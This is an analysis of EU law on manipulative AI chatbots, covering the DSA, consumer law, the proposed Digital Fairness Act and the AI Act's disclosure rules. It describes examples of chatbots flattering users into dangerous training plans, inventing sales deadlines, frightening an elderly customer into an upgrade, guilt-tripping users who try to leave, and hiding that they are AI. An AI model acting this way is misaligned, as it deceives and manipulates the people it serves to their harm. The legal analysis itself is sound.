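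The designation also lets vetted researchers request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks and how well the company reduces them. In principle, they could ask for the conversations needed to test the effect of the GPT-4o update, as suggested earlier. OpenAI would probably object that such conversations are private, so researchers might have to settle for anonymised extracts or statistics.

Lena-Maria Boswald of the think tank Interface expects the DSA to widen the risk duties that OpenAI already has under the AI Act, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). But the overlap may also help the company. Under recital 118 of the AI Act, when a designated service contains a general-purpose model, its provider should be presumed to have met the Act's corresponding risk duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover.

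### Can the ban on deceptive interfaces apply to words?

At first glance, Article 25 of the DSA seems to protect the well-being chatbot's users. It forbids online platforms to design, organise or operate their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It does not mention purpose or harm. A company "operates" its chatbot whether or not it designed each reply, so the ban would seem to cover learned manipulation.

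But Article 25 applies only to online platforms, meaning services that store what users provide and publish it at their request, and it exempts most small companies. The Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, so the article does not apply to it. Article 25 is more likely to cover Character.AI, because its users publish characters for others to talk to, and My AI, because it is part of Snapchat.

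Even on a platform, a chatbot's reply may not be part of the "interface", which the DSA defines as software such as a website or an app. A company could argue that the reply is content the interface displays, like a post on a social network. The counterargument is that people operate a chatbot through conversation instead of menus and buttons. If a user types that he wants to close his account and the chatbot makes him feel guilty, its reply has the same effect as a cancel button that is hard to find. On this view, Article 25 would cover words that steer how people use the service, such as pleading with a user who says goodbye. Applying it to advice about dizziness would be a stretch, because that advice concerns the user's life outside the app.

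Article 25 also excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR already covers. The directive covers most of what a company's chatbot says to keep customers or sell to them. The GDPR may apply when a chatbot exploits personal details it has stored. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, treats "nudging" and deceptive design as breaches of the GDPR's duty to process data fairly.

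### What consumer law adds

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies to traders, including any company that offers a chatbot to consumers as part of its business. It forbids misleading and aggressive practices before, during and after a sale. Such a practice is unlawful if it is likely to affect an average consumer's decision, even if it causes no harm.

A misleading practice doesn't have to be intentional either. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a customer asked his cable company when his contract ended, relied on the wrong date it gave him, and ended up paying for two services at once. The Court of Justice held that this was a misleading practice, even though the company had made a single mistake with one customer and had not meant to mislead him. A chatbot that gives customers false information in its provider's name is in much the same position as the employee who gave him the date.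 The provider could not rely on the Commission's exception for incidental hallucinations, which concerns only the AI Act.

The directive's main limit is that it covers only decisions about a product, such as whether to buy, pay for, keep or cancel it. It clearly covers the retailer's sales chatbot that invented deadlines, and probably the telecoms company's agent too, even if the elderly woman loses only €13. The directive's blacklist of practices that are always unfair includes materially inaccurate claims about the risk to a consumer's personal security if the consumer doesn't buy. The agent's remark that nobody would know if she fell could qualify if it was untrue, for instance because the phone she already had could call for help.

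The man with the training plan is in a worse position, because deciding to train twice a day is not a decision about a product. His lawyers could argue that the company misled him about the service, since the advice it sold for his well-being was dangerous. They could also argue that flattery kept him subscribed. Either argument might succeed, but neither would be mainly about the heart attack.

Consumer law gives the people it covers better remedies than Article 5 does. A complaint under the AI Act does not lead to compensation, but since 2022 the directive has required member states to give consumers harmed by an unfair practice access to compensation and, where relevant, a lower price or a way out of the contract. Consumer organisations can sue on behalf of many people, and Article 110 of the AI Act lets them do so for breaches of that Act too, so a group of users could be represented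 in court over a manipulative chatbot under both laws. For coordinated action against widespread infringements, each member state must set the maximum fine at 4% or more of the trader's turnover in the countries concerned.

For the heart attack, the new Product Liability Directive is a better fit. It covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and lets people claim compensation for death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm caused by a defective product, without proving that the company was at fault. It doesn't cover manipulation that causes no such damage.

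### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, two days after Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten manipulative online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported on a leaked draft. The proposal would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. In early December it was still at the start of the legislative process. Parliament and the Council must agree on a text, which would then apply 12 months after entering into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

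Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* lists the ten design practices that the leaked draft would ban. Six mainly concern ordinary shopping pages: making it much harder to cancel than to sign up, hiding prices or renewal terms, falsely suggesting that there is no alternative, repeating scarcity warnings at checkout, preselecting extra products, and using confusing double negatives. A chatbot could learn the other four without anyone designing them.

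| Practice in the leaked draft | Chatbot that might break the rule |
|---|---|
| False or unfounded claims about a product's availability or popularity | The retailer's sales chatbot that invents deadlines |
| Presenting the refusal of an offer as the wrong choice | The agent that tells an elderly customer what could happen if she doesn't upgrade |
| Constant pressure to change a choice the consumer has already made | The companion that pleads with users who have said goodbye |
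| Misleading notifications implying that somebody has contacted the user | A companion app whose alerts look like messages from a person |

The list does not include flattery or emotional manipulation as such, but the published proposal would let the Commission add practices to the blacklist without new legislation. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power and want it to cover the whole blacklist, not only the digital part. The Commission could use it to ban chatbots from guilt-tripping users who say goodbye as soon as it had good evidence of the practice, much faster than legislators could amend Article 5.

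Article 10 of the proposal would also generally ban interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording follows Article 25 of the DSA, but the ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, including OpenAI and the makers of companion apps. It would still be unclear whether a chatbot's reply is part of the interface. The ban would also still be limited to consumer decisions, at least if "otherwise" means that the manipulation, too, must concern economic behaviour.

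Two smaller changes would help users of companion chatbots. Sibony and colleagues note that continuing to use a service would expressly count as a decision that the law protects. That would cover a user who stays online because a companion made him feel guilty. The proposal would also recognise that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable if they are grave enough to impair judgement. A recent bereavement would probably qualify. Ordinary loneliness might not, but lonely adults would have a better argument than they have under Article 5(1)(b).

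The leaked draft contained specific rules for AI shopping agents and for chatbots that simulate personal relationships, according to Punto Informatico. According to *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the draft, users would have the right to switch off features that simulate a relationship to keep them talking. Such emotional manipulation would therefore remain lawful as long as users could turn it off.

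A right to switch a feature off works well for autoplay or points, which are separate pieces of software, but it is harder to apply to a clingy tone that a model learned in training. The provider would need a second version of the chatbot, with different instructions or weights, and would have to test that the clinginess had stopped. The people most attached to a companion chatbot are also probably the least likely to switch it off. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, criticises the proposal more generally for being too soft on addictive mechanisms.

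The proposal nevertheless treats dependence on an app as a problem in its own right. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a September 2026 proposal on children's online safety, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The Commission's impact assessment assigns a monetary value to lost time. With that value included, the rules would benefit consumers by an estimated €13.7 billion a year and cost companies €678 million a year in compliance, according to the same Chinese account. Under a law that counts lost time as a loss, the man whose companion keeps him online for 20 extra minutes a night would have much less to prove than under Article 5.

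### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers any system intended to interact directly with people, including chatbots, companion devices and agents. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. An authority does not have to prove intent or harm, and it can often establish a breach by opening the product and reading the first screen.

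On 20 July 2026 the Commission published non-binding guidelines on how to comply, which Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* summarises. The notice must appear no later than the first interaction, for example as a plain sentence at the start of a chat or a permanent badge near the text box. Calling the system an "assistant" or adding a line to the terms and conditions is not enough. Providers should take extra care where users may include children or older people.

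This would help against some of the deception described earlier. A "therapist" character that avoids admitting that it is an AI system undermines a notice of this kind, and a provider that knew about it would struggle to defend its notice as clear. But sycophancy can work even on people who know they are talking to an AI system, as nearly everyone who opens ChatGPT does. The man with the training plan knew that his well-being coach was a chatbot and believed its praise anyway, perhaps because he thought a machine had no reason to flatter him. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, an AI label did not weaken the influence of flattery.

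The notice would have to tell users something they don't know, such as that the chatbot learned from ratings and tends to agree with users. Article 50 does not require that. The closest requirement in the guidelines is that agents acting autonomously must also disclose on whose behalf they are acting, and repeat this at key steps, such as when a user authorises something. An elderly customer who reads that the agent works for the telecoms company has some reason to doubt its concern about her falling. A user whose chatbot flatters him gets no such warning, because the chatbot is not selling him anything.

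These rules compare with the manipulation ban as follows.

| Rule | What triggers it | Whom it binds | Intent or significant harm needed? | Manipulation learned in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A manipulative or deceptive technique that distorts a decision | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Significant harm, caused or likely; intent disputed | Covered on the Commission's reading, unless incidental |
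| AI Act, Article 55, and the Code | A model with systemic risk | Providers of the most capable models | Neither, but the risk must be systemic | Covered if it works at scale; one-to-one sycophancy mostly is not |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Designation as a very large service | Very large platforms and search engines, including ChatGPT | Neither | Covered, at least in ChatGPT's search answers |
| DSA, Article 25 | An interface that deceives or manipulates | Online platforms, so not ChatGPT | Neither | Uncertain for a chatbot's words |
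| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | A practice likely to change a decision about a product | Traders | Neither | Covered if it concerns buying, paying or cancelling |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposal) | An interface likely to manipulate, or a blacklisted practice | Traders with an online interface | Neither | Probably covered for consumer decisions, including continued use |
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | A system that interacts directly with people | Providers | Neither | Not covered; requires only a notice |
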